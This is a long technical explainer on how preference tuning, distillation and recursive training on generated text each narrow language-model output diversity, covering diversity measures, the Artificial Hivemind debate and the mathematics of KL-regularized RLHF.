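# Separating diversity loss caused by preference tuning from diversity loss caused by training on generated text

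## Three causes of narrower output and why they are confused

A large language model generates text by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), drawing one at random according to those probabilities, and repeating. The same prompt can therefore lead to different answers. Output diversity is how much a model's answers differ from one another, for one prompt or across prompts. Chatbots often have less of it than the human text they learned from. A chatbot asked fifty times for a metaphor about time, for example, may compare it to a river in half its replies. The loss affects more than style. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) notes that some methods for solving hard problems sample many answers and need them to differ, and that a narrowed model risks imposing a single perspective on contested questions.

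At least three processes can narrow a model's output. Preference tuning trains a model toward answers that people or a judge model prefer. Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs. Recursive training runs over several rounds, training each model on text that its predecessor produced. These processes often act on the same chatbot, so it is easy to blame one for a loss of diversity that another caused.

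### From pretraining to release and back

In pretraining, the first stage, developers collect a very large corpus, much of it web pages, and adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its predictions) until it predicts that corpus well. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives but has not been tuned to follow instructions. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers released the data and checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and code, and then further training on long documents.

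In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the base model to reproduce example answers to prompts, which teaches it to answer a question instead of continuing it. Preference tuning usually follows. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) omits the reward model and trains the language model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected.

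Many developers add a stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term from *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an earlier open model family. RLVR keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a function that checks something a program can test, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

After a model is released, people publish text it generates, and web crawlers collect that text along with everything else. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of crawlable web pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had generated or edited. Some of that text enters the next pretraining corpus. Developers also generate training text on purpose, so model output becomes training data for later models in both ways.

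### Where each cause acts

Preference tuning happens late in training, when the model can already give many different answers, and shifts probability among them. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) happens at an adjacent stage and can also narrow output, but its reward is based on tests of correctness rather than people's preferences, so any diversity lost at that stage should be counted separately.

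Distillation occurs wherever the training text came from another model, usually in SFT. The student is trained only on what the teacher produced, so if the teacher nearly always compares time to a river, the student can learn to do the same without any preference tuning of its own.

Recursive training can narrow output over a series of models, as each learns from text generated by earlier ones. That text may enter through the pretraining corpus or be generated deliberately for training. Each round uses a finite sample of the current model's output, so an unusual expression may not appear in the sample, and the next model then has no example of it to learn from.

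One round of recursive training is hard to tell from distillation, since the predecessor is in effect the teacher. But a distilled student's output is narrow mainly because its teacher's already was, while recursive training can lose rare content even when the first model in the series copied human writing faithfully, because every round adds its own sampling loss.

### Two collapses with similar names

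The term "mode collapse" comes from research on generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) uses it for a generator that maps several different inputs to the same output. (A mode is a peak in a probability distribution.) For language models, it now means a concentration of output on a few answers after tuning. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) use "model collapse" for a degenerative process in which one model's output pollutes the next model's training data. In early model collapse, the model loses information about the tails of the original distribution, meaning its rare content. In late model collapse, the model's distribution has little resemblance to the original and often much less variance.

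Mode collapse happens to a single model during tuning, while model collapse builds up over a series of models. The literature does not separate them this clearly. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) annotated 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions of model collapse. One of these, in which modes of the real data disappear or blur together, is sometimes called "mode collapse". Several others concern a model's error on real data and do not directly involve diversity. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (late 2025) reported that the field still had no general definition.

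Loose terms lead to mistakes about cause. In a toy version of recursive training, a researcher fits a bell curve to some data, samples from the fitted curve, fits a new curve to the samples, and repeats. The variance shrinks toward zero, while the distance between the current curve and the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues split this distance into a part due to the mean and a part due to the spread, and found that all of the unlimited growth is in the mean, which drifts at random. Blaming the lost variance for the growing distance would therefore be a mistake. They also describe two research groups that disagreed about the same figure, which showed an image model's error doubling by the fifth round and then levelling off. One group called this collapse because any increase in error met its definition, while the other said the model had avoided collapse because the error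 did not keep growing.

### One symptom, several histories

Better terms would not end the confusion, because the processes can produce the same visible result. For example, a chatbot that keeps writing "time is a river" could have developed this pattern in any of three ways.

The model's developers may have started from a base model that used a wide range of metaphors and fine-tuned it on varied answers by human writers. During preference tuning, raters may then have chosen the familiar river metaphor over stranger ones so often that the model learned to give it most of the probability.

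Alternatively, the developers may have done no preference tuning. They may have taken their SFT answers from a single teacher model that often wrote about rivers, and the student learned to do the same.

Output may also have narrowed before any tuning. In that case, metaphors from earlier models filled part of the web, later models were trained on those pages, and rarer comparisons gradually disappeared over successive rounds of training. The base model's output was already narrow when its developers received it.

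Fifty answers sampled from the finished chatbot are no basis for deciding which of the three causes made them similar. Possibly none of them did, since human writers also compare time to a river. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reported the river metaphor across 25 models but left the cause open. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes that the answers were as uniform as that study described.

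*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, an early attempt to measure how much each tuning step contributes to diversity loss, measured the diversity of a model's next-token predictions separately from the diversity of its finished answers. It found that SFT and reward-based tuning affected the two differently. Such measurements may help identify the stage at which a loss arose, but they don't yet identify the cause, because a stage can contain more than one.

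Users noticed that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was far more confident and repetitive than the base model, and many attributed this to RLHF. But OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, not trained it with RLHF. The follow-up post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* presented early experiments in which the collapse was stronger in this model than in models that did undergo RLHF, some of which gave more varied output than base models. Preference tuning could still have contributed indirectly if a preference-tuned model produced some of the samples used for SFT.

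### Stages that contain each other

Other models now write much of the text used in SFT and preference tuning, although developers often group these stages under the word "alignment", which suggests that human judgement shapes the model. The SFT stage for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 is distillation. Karouzos and colleagues count about 2.3 million examples with completions from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Ettinger and colleagues report that, for one set of programming prompts, the team generated up to 16 responses per prompt with QwQ-32B and kept those that passed test cases from another model, GPT-4.1.

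The preference stage can also include generated text. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes a recipe that pairs the outputs of two existing models and labels the larger model's answer as better without comparing the two. DPO on such pairs pushes the student toward the larger model's text. Olmo 3 uses pairs of this kind, so if its output narrows during DPO, the objective, the generated text, or both may be responsible.

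Karouzos and colleagues criticize earlier studies for not separating the training method from the composition of the data. One study had blamed DPO for the loss of diversity in storytelling, another the reward step in creative tasks, and another SFT in reasoning. There is good reason to suspect the data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that SFT has no built-in bias toward narrowness, that output can be less or more varied than the target text depending on the model and dataset, and that further fine-tuning can correct either problem.

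The base model is not a reliable baseline either, because its pretraining text may already contain model output. The web page *Generative AI mode collapse* argues that ChatGPT's text has spread so widely that even models without RLHF imitate its narrowness. If so, narrowness caused by preference tuning in one company's model spreads through the web to another company's model, where it looks like a property of pretraining.

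### Attribution as a counterfactual

To say that a step caused a loss is to make a claim about a model that may not exist. The effect of a step is the difference between the model as trained and the same model trained without that step, all else equal. With D for any measure of output diversity:

loss due to a step = D(model trained without the step) − D(model as trained)

Isolating each cause requires a different comparison model. For preference tuning, the comparison model goes through the same pretraining, SFT and RLVR but skips the preference stage. For distillation, the only difference is that human writers, instead of the teacher model, answer the SFT prompts. For recursive training, the comparison model is pretrained on a corpus of the same size and subject matter, with human text in place of the generated text.

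The drop in diversity from one checkpoint to the next is a different quantity from the effect defined above. Suppose a base model scores 100 for diversity, then 40 after SFT and 35 after DPO. Measured between checkpoints, SFT accounts for 60 of the 65 points lost. Now suppose that applying DPO directly to the base model would have lowered its score to 45. The finished model would then have scored 45 without SFT and 35 with it, so SFT's effect is 10 points. DPO's effect is 5 points, since the model scored 40 without it. The two effects add up to 15 points rather than 65 because either step alone would have caused most of the loss.

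Holding all else equal may mean training a large model again. Published models sometimes come close to this comparison. The Olmo 3 team trained one series, RL-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO. Because the series omits both steps, it cannot show how much of a loss each one caused. A training step may also reveal narrowness that was already there. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) found that answers were already very similar straight after SFT, either because SFT had induced the similarity or because it had revealed a habit latent in the base model. Checkpoints alone cannot distinguish these explanations, and they argue that doing so requires intervening on the training data.

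### What a misread cause costs

Each cause has a different remedy. If the preference objective narrows output, developers can change it, for instance by adding a term that rewards varied output. If the cause is a teacher model, they can use more teachers with different training. If the cause is repeated training on generated text, they can keep human text in the corpus. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance degraded only slightly.

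Each remedy can fail when applied to the wrong cause. A gentler preference objective will not restore metaphors that a base model never learned. Using ten teacher models helps little if all ten favour the same metaphor. A corpus rich in human writing does not stop a later preference stage from narrowing the model's output. From the Olmo 3 checkpoints, Karouzos and colleagues infer that more teachers would slow the loss of diversity but not necessarily raise the final level of diversity, and that raising that level seems to require a change of algorithm. They did not train models to test this.

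They also conclude that changes made when a model is used cannot restore the lost diversity on their own. But they base this on one intervention, suppressing the reasoning that some Olmo 3 models write out before answering, which did not bring diversity back. The conclusion looks too broad, because Schaeffer and colleagues reliably raised measured diversity by prompting alone when they re-examined the Hivemind results.

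Some remedies for lost diversity make the loss worse. Developers often filter generated text before training on it to guard against model collapse. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies filters that compare generated samples with a reference set covering only part of the real data, as might happen when hospitals cannot pool their records. Such a filter keeps samples that resemble the local data, discards rare cases that matter elsewhere, and speeds up the collapse. Filtering by preference carries a different risk. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) analyses loops in which a fixed reward selects the text for each round and the model tends to settle on a narrow set of high-scoring outputs. Earlier work had suggested that only fresh real data could prevent this, but the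 paper proves that selecting with several different reward functions can also preserve diversity under certain conditions. A developer who mistook such a loop for ordinary recursive training might pay for human text when changing the selection would have been enough.

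## How output diversity is measured and what the measures miss

The effect of a training step, as defined above, is the difference between two values of D, where D can be any measure of output diversity. For the same pair of models, one reasonable measure can show a fall in diversity while another shows none. A score also needs a baseline, because a similarity of 0.8 between a chatbot's answers means little without knowing how similar people's answers to the same prompt would be.

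### Within a prompt, across prompts and across models

Diversity within a prompt is how much one chatbot's answers vary when it gets the same request many times, such as fifty requests for a metaphor about time. Diversity across prompts is how much its answers vary between different requests, such as metaphors about time, love and ambition. Diversity across models is how much the answers of different chatbots vary for the same request. A chatbot that always compares time to a river, love to a fire and ambition to a ladder has no diversity within a prompt but plenty across prompts. If every other chatbot gives the same three answers, there is no diversity across models either.

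*Richness Is Not Evenness* (Srivastava, 2026) gives an exact relation between the first two kinds for next-token predictions. Let A be the average chance that two tokens drawn in the same context match, and let V be the variation in the predicted probabilities from one context to another. Two tokens drawn from the average of the predictions over all contexts then match with probability A − V. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, A was 0.90 and V was 0.88 at a setting that nearly always picks the most likely token. Two tokens drawn in the same context would therefore match about 90% of the time on average, but two drawn from the averaged predictions would match only about 2% of the time.

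A long text can look varied even if the model gives only one answer to each prompt. Researchers who study tuning often sample many answers to one prompt, while those who study recursive training often count words in a large body of generated text. Diversity can fall by one of these measures without falling by the other.

### Counting distinct answers

Suppose a researcher sorts a model's answers into types, such as river metaphors and thief metaphors, and type i makes up a share pᵢ of the answers. Richness is the number of types that appear, however rare they are. Collision probability is the chance that two independent draws are of the same type:

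C = Σ pᵢ²

It equals 1 if the model has only one answer and 1/n if it has n equally common answers. Both measures belong to a family called Rényi entropy, which has an adjustable order α:

H_α = log₂(Σ pᵢ^α) / (1 − α)

A higher order gives more weight to common types. Order 0 gives the logarithm of richness. The limit at order 1 is Shannon entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. Order 2 gives collision entropy, −log₂ C. As the order goes to infinity, only the most common type matters, and the result is min-entropy, −log₂ of the largest share.

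Ecologists use the same mathematics to compare habitats, and they usually convert the entropy into a Hill number, 2 to the power H_α, which is an effective number of types. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) explains that n equally common types have a Hill number of n at every order, and that for any other distribution the Hill number decreases as the order rises.

Suppose a model's answers to a prompt fall into six types with shares (0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05). After more training, they fall into four types with shares (0.3, 0.25, 0.25, 0.2).

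| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Richness (Hill number of order 0) | 6 | 4 |
| Hill number of order 1 | 4.17 | 3.96 |
| Hill number of order 2 | 3.17 | 3.92 |
| Hill number of infinite order | 2.00 | 3.33 |
| Collision probability | 0.315 | 0.255 |

Training removed two types and evened out the rest. Richness fell by a third, which is a loss of diversity, but collision probability also fell, so two answers are now less likely to match, which is a gain. Both results are correct. *Functional zoning of biodiversity profiles* (2023) gives the general rule that if two curves of Hill number against order cross, the ranking depends on the order chosen. In this example they cross between orders 1 and 2. Someone worried about rare answers disappearing should look at low orders, and someone worried that most users will receive the same answer should look at high ones.

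Low orders are harder to estimate, because a rare type may not turn up in the sample. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), which compares the variety of factual claims that models make, points out that the same number of samples may capture nearly all of a narrow model's claims but miss many of a varied model's, which makes the difference between them look too small. The paper corrects for this by estimating each sample's coverage (the share of the model's output that belongs to types already seen) and reducing every sample to the lowest coverage among the models. Collision probability is easier to estimate, because the share of matching pairs in a random sample is an unbiased estimate of it at any sample size.

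### Similarity instead of identity

Long answers rarely repeat word for word, so researchers often measure how similar they are. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and near 0 if the texts are unrelated. For n answers with vectors z₁ to zₙ, the mean pairwise embedding distance is

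1 − [2 / (n(n − 1))] Σ cos(zᵢ, zⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

The average similarity in this formula is a form of collision probability with partial credit. A pair of answers might count for 0.7 where an exact-match rule would give it 0. Like collision probability, the average depends mostly on the common answers. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that an average cosine similarity of 0.8 could come from one dominant metaphor with a minority of very different ones, or from mild rephrasings that are all about equally far apart.

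*The Vendi Score* (2022) turns pairwise similarities into an effective number of distinct answers. Put the similarities in an n × n matrix K with ones on the diagonal, and let λᵢ be the eigenvalues of K/n, which sum to 1. Then

Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The Vendi Score is 1 for n identical answers and n for n answers with no similarity to one another. For two answers with a similarity of 0.7, the normalized similarity matrix has eigenvalues 0.85 and 0.15, which give a score of about 1.5. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to other orders. It recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, because these are sensitive to rare items, and infinite order for detecting duplicates.

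Similarity measures can also give conflicting results. Schaeffer and colleagues collected metaphors on 12 topics from 15 models. Metaphors about time were the least diverse by mean pairwise distance within a model, but among the two most diverse by effective rank, a relative of the Vendi Score that measures how many directions the answers spread in. The answers about time clustered tightly around the river metaphor, but varied slightly in many directions.

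### GPT-2 trained on its own text

Srivastava shows that the conflict between orders also occurs in real training. Srivastava fine-tuned GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, in each of nine rounds of recursive training. The main variable is the temperature at which the model generates its training text. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, a lower one shifts probability toward likely tokens, and a higher one shifts it toward unlikely tokens.

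To measure the results, Srivastava sampled from every model with identical settings and compared word frequencies after round nine with those before the first round. There were five runs at each temperature. At a training temperature of 0.70 every order of entropy fell, and at 1.25 every order rose. Between these, each order turned from loss to gain at a different point:

| Order | What it depends on | Temperature where loss turns to gain |
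|---|---|---|
| Infinite (min-entropy) | Share of the most common word | 0.927 |
| 2 (collision entropy) | Mostly the common words | 0.962 |
| 1 (Shannon entropy) | Common and rarer words | 0.997 |
| 0 (richness) | Number of distinct words | 1.035 |

These temperatures are interpolated between the ones tested, so the third decimal is not precise. Their order is more certain, because it held in all 4,000 random resamplings of the five runs. At the four tested temperatures from 0.95 to 1.02, the model ended with fewer distinct words, and its most common word made up a smaller share of its text. At a temperature of 1, it lost 43% of its distinct words in texts of equal length, while collision entropy rose by 0.94 bits.

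The gain came from the most common words. "The" fell from 4.9% of the text to 1.8%, and the ten words most common at the start, all function words, accounted for slightly more than the whole fall in collision probability. When Srivastava removed the fifty most common words from the count, all four entropies fell. A drop in function words may mean worse grammar rather than richer content, but word counts can't distinguish the two. The model also became worse at predicting human writing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and it was 3.8 times as high on Jane Austen's *Persuasion*, which Srivastava had kept out of the training data.

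Text length also changes the result. When Srivastava counted only the first 13,000 words of each text, the loss of distinct words was 24% instead of 43%. In every run, the model's passages of up to 1,000 words contained more distinct words after nine rounds than before, so a short sample would have suggested that its vocabulary had become richer.

Min-entropy also turned before richness in four other settings: GPT-2 with a lighter form of fine-tuning, a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, and German and Hindi versions of GPT-2. The Hindi result rests on interpolation alone. The temperatures at which the measures turned varied across settings, and for three-word phrases in English GPT-2, richness turned first. The exact figures therefore describe one small model and one way of counting, but the disagreement between orders is more general.

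Srivastava then fine-tuned GPT-2 on human text, with no recursive training. Richness fell by 0.64 bits, or roughly a third of the distinct words, and min-entropy rose by 0.43 bits. The two measures moved in opposite directions, as before, but perplexity improved, falling to 0.60 times its starting value. We would expect a model fine-tuned on a handful of old books to drop words those books never use.

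A researcher therefore can't infer the cause of a change in diversity from its direction. Fewer distinct words may mean that a model is losing rare content over rounds of self-training or learning a human author's vocabulary. A rise in collision entropy does not rule out damage either. Using several orders together gives a fuller description, but in Srivastava's tests both kinds of training produced the same combination of a loss and a gain.

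A model's default sampling settings can make distinct-word counts and collision entropy move in opposite directions. When the chat model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct was trained on its own text without the least likely tokens, it lost 59% of its distinct words while collision entropy rose. Srivastava traced the rise to a penalty on repeated tokens in the model's default sampling settings, and without the penalty both measures fell. Reusing the same random draws in every round can also create an artefact that looks like a real loss of words.

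### Noise counts as diversity

A model that produces gibberish scores high on most of these measures. After training on text sampled at a temperature of 1.5, Srivastava's GPT-2 had about three and a half times as many distinct words, but its perplexity was 110 times as high. A partial recovery in diversity can mislead in the same way. In a series where the training text included only the most likely tokens, raising the temperature from 1.00 to 1.18 reduced the loss of collision entropy from 1.49 to 1.26 bits, but perplexity went from 12 to 37 times its starting value.

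Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, include a coherence check in their diversity score. They use a base model to measure how unpredictable the last answer in a set is, given the others. This measure is low for repetitive answers because the earlier ones make the last one easy to predict. Random characters stay unpredictable however many answers come before them, so they multiply the measure by a coherence term, which is low when the base model assigns the individual answers low probability.

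Researchers tested the score on sets of answers that human writers had deliberately made varied or repetitive. It separated the two kinds with up to 85% accuracy, compared with 90% for an older embedding method. It gave low scores to pure noise, but with one base model, Qwen2.5-3B, it scored scrambled text at 0.29 and coherent text with several distinct ideas at 0.19. Other researchers discard bad answers before measuring diversity, so their results depend on how they judge quality.

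### The Artificial Hivemind and its baseline

The best-known evidence that chatbots give similar answers comes from Jiang and colleagues. They collected 26,000 open-ended queries that real users had sent to chatbots and tested more than 70 models on a set of 100. They sampled 50 answers per model to each query. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity among one model's answers to one query was above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82.

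For each query, they also pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models and picked out the 50 most similar. On average, these came from about eight different models. If each model had its own distinctive answers, all 50 would have come from one model.

Judging whether 0.8 is high requires a null, the similarity expected without unusual convergence. Jiang and colleagues compared their figures with pairs of answers to *different* queries, whose similarity is typically 0.1 to 0.2. The October 2026 revision of their paper calls these pairs only a reference.

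Schaeffer and colleagues consider this null far too weak because it compares answers to different questions, such as a blurb for an invented religion and an answer about doubling the oxygen in the air. Any two writers' answers to the same question will be more similar than that. Using answers from 43 of the original models, shared by Jiang and colleagues, they built a stricter null from pairs of answers to the same query that use different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. They identified different ideas by clustering the answers' embeddings and, separately, by having a language model label each answer's main idea.

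The median similarity of these different-idea pairs was 0.72 with clustering and 0.70 with labels, compared with 0.11 for unrelated answers. The share above 0.8 was 32% with clustering and 20% with labels, so two answers can pass the threshold for "convergence" without sharing an idea.

Some of the effect remains. Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of same-query pairs scored above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, which is two to three times the rate for different-idea pairs. The stricter null may also hide part of the convergence. It uses chatbot answers, so if chatbots share a style when they discuss the same topic, that style raises the null.

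The reanalysis also corrects Jiang and colleagues' description of the metaphors for time as two main clusters, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each of the original study's answers compared time to, and found rivers in 90% of them and weaving in only 3%. The remaining answers used many other images. This rules out two clusters, but the answers are still extremely concentrated on one image. Time is an unusually favourable case for finding such concentration, however, because it was the least diverse of the twelve topics by the original study's own measure.

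The count of eight models per set of 50 answers also lacks a null, because nobody has worked out the count for 25 independent writers answering the same query. If an answer's content did not depend on which model wrote it, the expected count would be about 22, so eight lies between complete separation and complete mixing.

The largest gap in both studies is the lack of a human baseline. If nine people in ten also compared time to a river, the models would be reproducing human habits faithfully. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource human answers to three prompts but did not use the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

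### Comparisons with people

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, found human answers in an existing dataset, OpenAssistant, for which volunteers had written replies to prompts. They chose 390 prompts in 13 languages, most with about three human replies, and sampled 50 answers to each from 23 models. The average cosine similarities were:

| Pair of answers to the same prompt | Average similarity |
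|---|---|
| Same model, sampled twice | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

The gap between one model and several people is 0.200, but this compares repeated answers from one author with answers from three. No volunteer answered the same prompt fifty times, and a person who did might be just as repetitive. Comparing different models with different people is fairer, and that gap is 0.093. Models were more alike than people in 12 of the 13 languages, all except Basque. This is good evidence that models converge somewhat, though much less than the comparison with unrelated answers suggests.

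Davey and colleagues checked whether length explained the larger gap, since the models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and the human answers 585. Cutting every answer to 500 characters hardly changed the gap when they measured it with one of their other embedding models or by overlapping letter sequences. But this compares the openings of the models' long answers with human answers that are mostly complete, so it only partly controls for length. They also found that the smallest models seemed very diverse in Japanese and Basque because their output was incoherent.

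Some researchers argue that convergence in so many languages is evidence against English-centred pretraining or reinforcement learning as the sole cause. But such convergence is not evidence against tuning as the sole cause, because one preference-tuning stage could narrow a model's answers in every language.

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller comparison of answers to a survey question about how drone operators should handle people's data. Average similarity was 0.535 among answers from language models and 0.347 among human answers. But a typical model answer mentioned four themes, while a typical human answer mentioned only one. Two answers that each list several themes are likely to overlap, so part of the higher similarity may come from model answers covering more themes.

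### Diversity relative to a target

Once a human baseline exists, it can become part of the measure. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* defines the collision gap as the model's collision probability minus that of a target population answering the same prompt:

collision gap = C(model) − C(target)

A positive gap means the model repeats itself more than the population does, and a negative gap means it is too varied. The paper also uses the ratio C(model) / C(target). A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as the people it is meant to represent. Neither measure penalizes a model for nearly always giving the same answer if nearly everyone in the population does too.

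The paper applied this measure to four small chat models answering opinion surveys in the role of particular demographic groups. Before fine-tuning, three models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth had a ratio close to 1. On programming problems, where the paper compared program structure instead of looking for exact matches, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, with two models too varied and two too narrow. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 human survey answers, all four models had median survey ratios within 10% of 1. However, a small amount of fine-tuning could move the ratio further from 1. On one survey, the model that began close to 1 rose to 2.2 before it recovered.

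The paper also proves a limit on the gap:

|C(model) − C(target)| ≤ √KL(target ‖ model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much worse the model predicts the target's answers than a perfect model would. If the KL divergence is 0.01, the collision gap can be at most 0.1. A model that predicts a population's answers well enough must therefore have about the same diversity as the population.

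A gap of zero does not mean that the model's answers match the target distribution. In the six-type example above, if a model swapped the shares of the most common and the rarest answers, its collision probability would still be 0.315 and its gap would be zero, but it would strongly favour an answer that few people give. The gap also depends on the chosen target and, like other scores, does not identify the cause of diversity loss.

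### Same meaning, different form

Most of the evidence on the Hivemind is based on embeddings, which reflect meaning better than form. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight people to judge the similarity of 90 pairs of answers. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with their judgments of meaning, but only 0.14, too weak to distinguish from zero, with their judgments of form, such as the use of lists or the length of the answer. A method that matches answers sentence by sentence had a correlation of 0.61 with the judgments of meaning.

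They then compared 18 models on 25 measures covering meaning, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style. For each measure they calculated

N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

where D_within is the average distance between answers by the same model to one prompt, D_between is the distance between answers by different models to one prompt, and D_random is the distance between randomly paired answers. If N is 1, different models are as close to each other as a model is to itself. If it is 0, they are as far apart as random pairs.

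N was 0.91 for embedding similarity but 0.34 for BLEU, a measure of shared wording, and only about 0.1 for how answers open and close. The models' answers were similar in meaning but worded differently. But much of the high embedding figure comes from the choice of random pairs, most of which answer different prompts, the same weak null as in the Hivemind study. The raw embedding distance between models was 0.176, about 1.7 times the distance within a model.

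Qiu and colleagues also followed five model families from 2024 to 2026. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, but answers from different models became less alike on 14 of 21, including measures of wording and sentence-level content. The embedding distance between models still shrank by 10%, so a study that used only embeddings would have found models converging.

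## How preference tuning narrows output

The mathematics of preference tuning gives a reason to expect it to reduce diversity, although a diversity score alone cannot identify the cause of a loss. RLHF has an explicit objective, and a short calculation gives the distribution of answers that best satisfies it. Comparing that distribution with the starting model's shows which answers training should make rarer, and by how much.

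### The objective and its optimum

RLHF starts from a reference model, usually the model as it stood after SFT. Developers train a copy of it to maximize

J(π) = E[R(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, R(y) is the reward for answer y, and E is the average over answers that π generates. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the reference. Here the KL divergence is the average, over answers that π generates, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under π divided by its probability under the reference. It grows as π shifts probability to answers that the reference rarely gives. The coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty.

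GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive the optimum by folding both terms into one. Define a new distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The objective can then be rewritten as

J(π) = −β KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z

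Z does not depend on π, so the objective is highest when the KL divergence is smallest. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions, so the maximum is at π = π*. Perfect training therefore multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(R(y)/β) and rescales the results so they sum to 1.

Z cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] × exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / β)

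If the two answers have equal rewards, the last factor is 1 and they keep the ratio they had in the reference model. If the rewards differ by 1 and β is 0.1, the factor is exp(10), so training multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-reward answer by about 22,000. With β at 1, the same gap multiplies the odds by only 2.7. The effect depends only on R/β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards.

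Preference tuning does not necessarily narrow output. For example, a reference model might compare time to a river, a thief or a weaver with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reward model might assign a reward of 1.0 to the river and the thief and 1.2 to the weaver.

| β | River | Thief | Weaver | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
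| 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9998 | 1.00 |

As β falls, the reward first offsets the reference model's preference for rivers, and the answers become more even. At lower values of β, weaver answers dominate. According to GX-Chen and colleagues, two answers with different rewards become equally likely when β equals the reward gap divided by the gap in log-probability under the reference model. In one of their simulations, this formula put the switch between answers at about β = 0.132, and the preferred answer changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

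### When raters favour familiar text

In the table, the reward happened to favour the rarest answer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human raters usually push the other way. They cite psychological research in which people like text more, and judge it truer, when it is familiar and easy to process. They call the resulting tilt in preference data typicality bias and model it as

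R(y) = R_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

where R_true is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. The logarithm of the base model's probability stands in for familiarity, because a base model learns what text is usually like. Putting this reward into the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(R_true(y)/β)

The bias raises the reference distribution to a power above 1, which makes likely answers likelier and unlikely ones rarer. If the three metaphors are equally good and α equals β, the power is 2. Squaring their probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and dividing each square by the sum of the squares gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Collision probability rises from 0.38 to 0.50, although no rater thought the river metaphor was better on its merits. At power 4, the river metaphor's probability would be 0.87. The effect is like lowering the sampling temperature, except that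 it applies to whole answers and training makes it permanent.

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness score, and measured how probable each answer was under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. An answer one standard deviation more probable than the other in its pair had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of the higher helpfulness score. The fitted values of α were 0.57 and 0.65, each with a standard error of 0.07. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and controlled for correctness, the values fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

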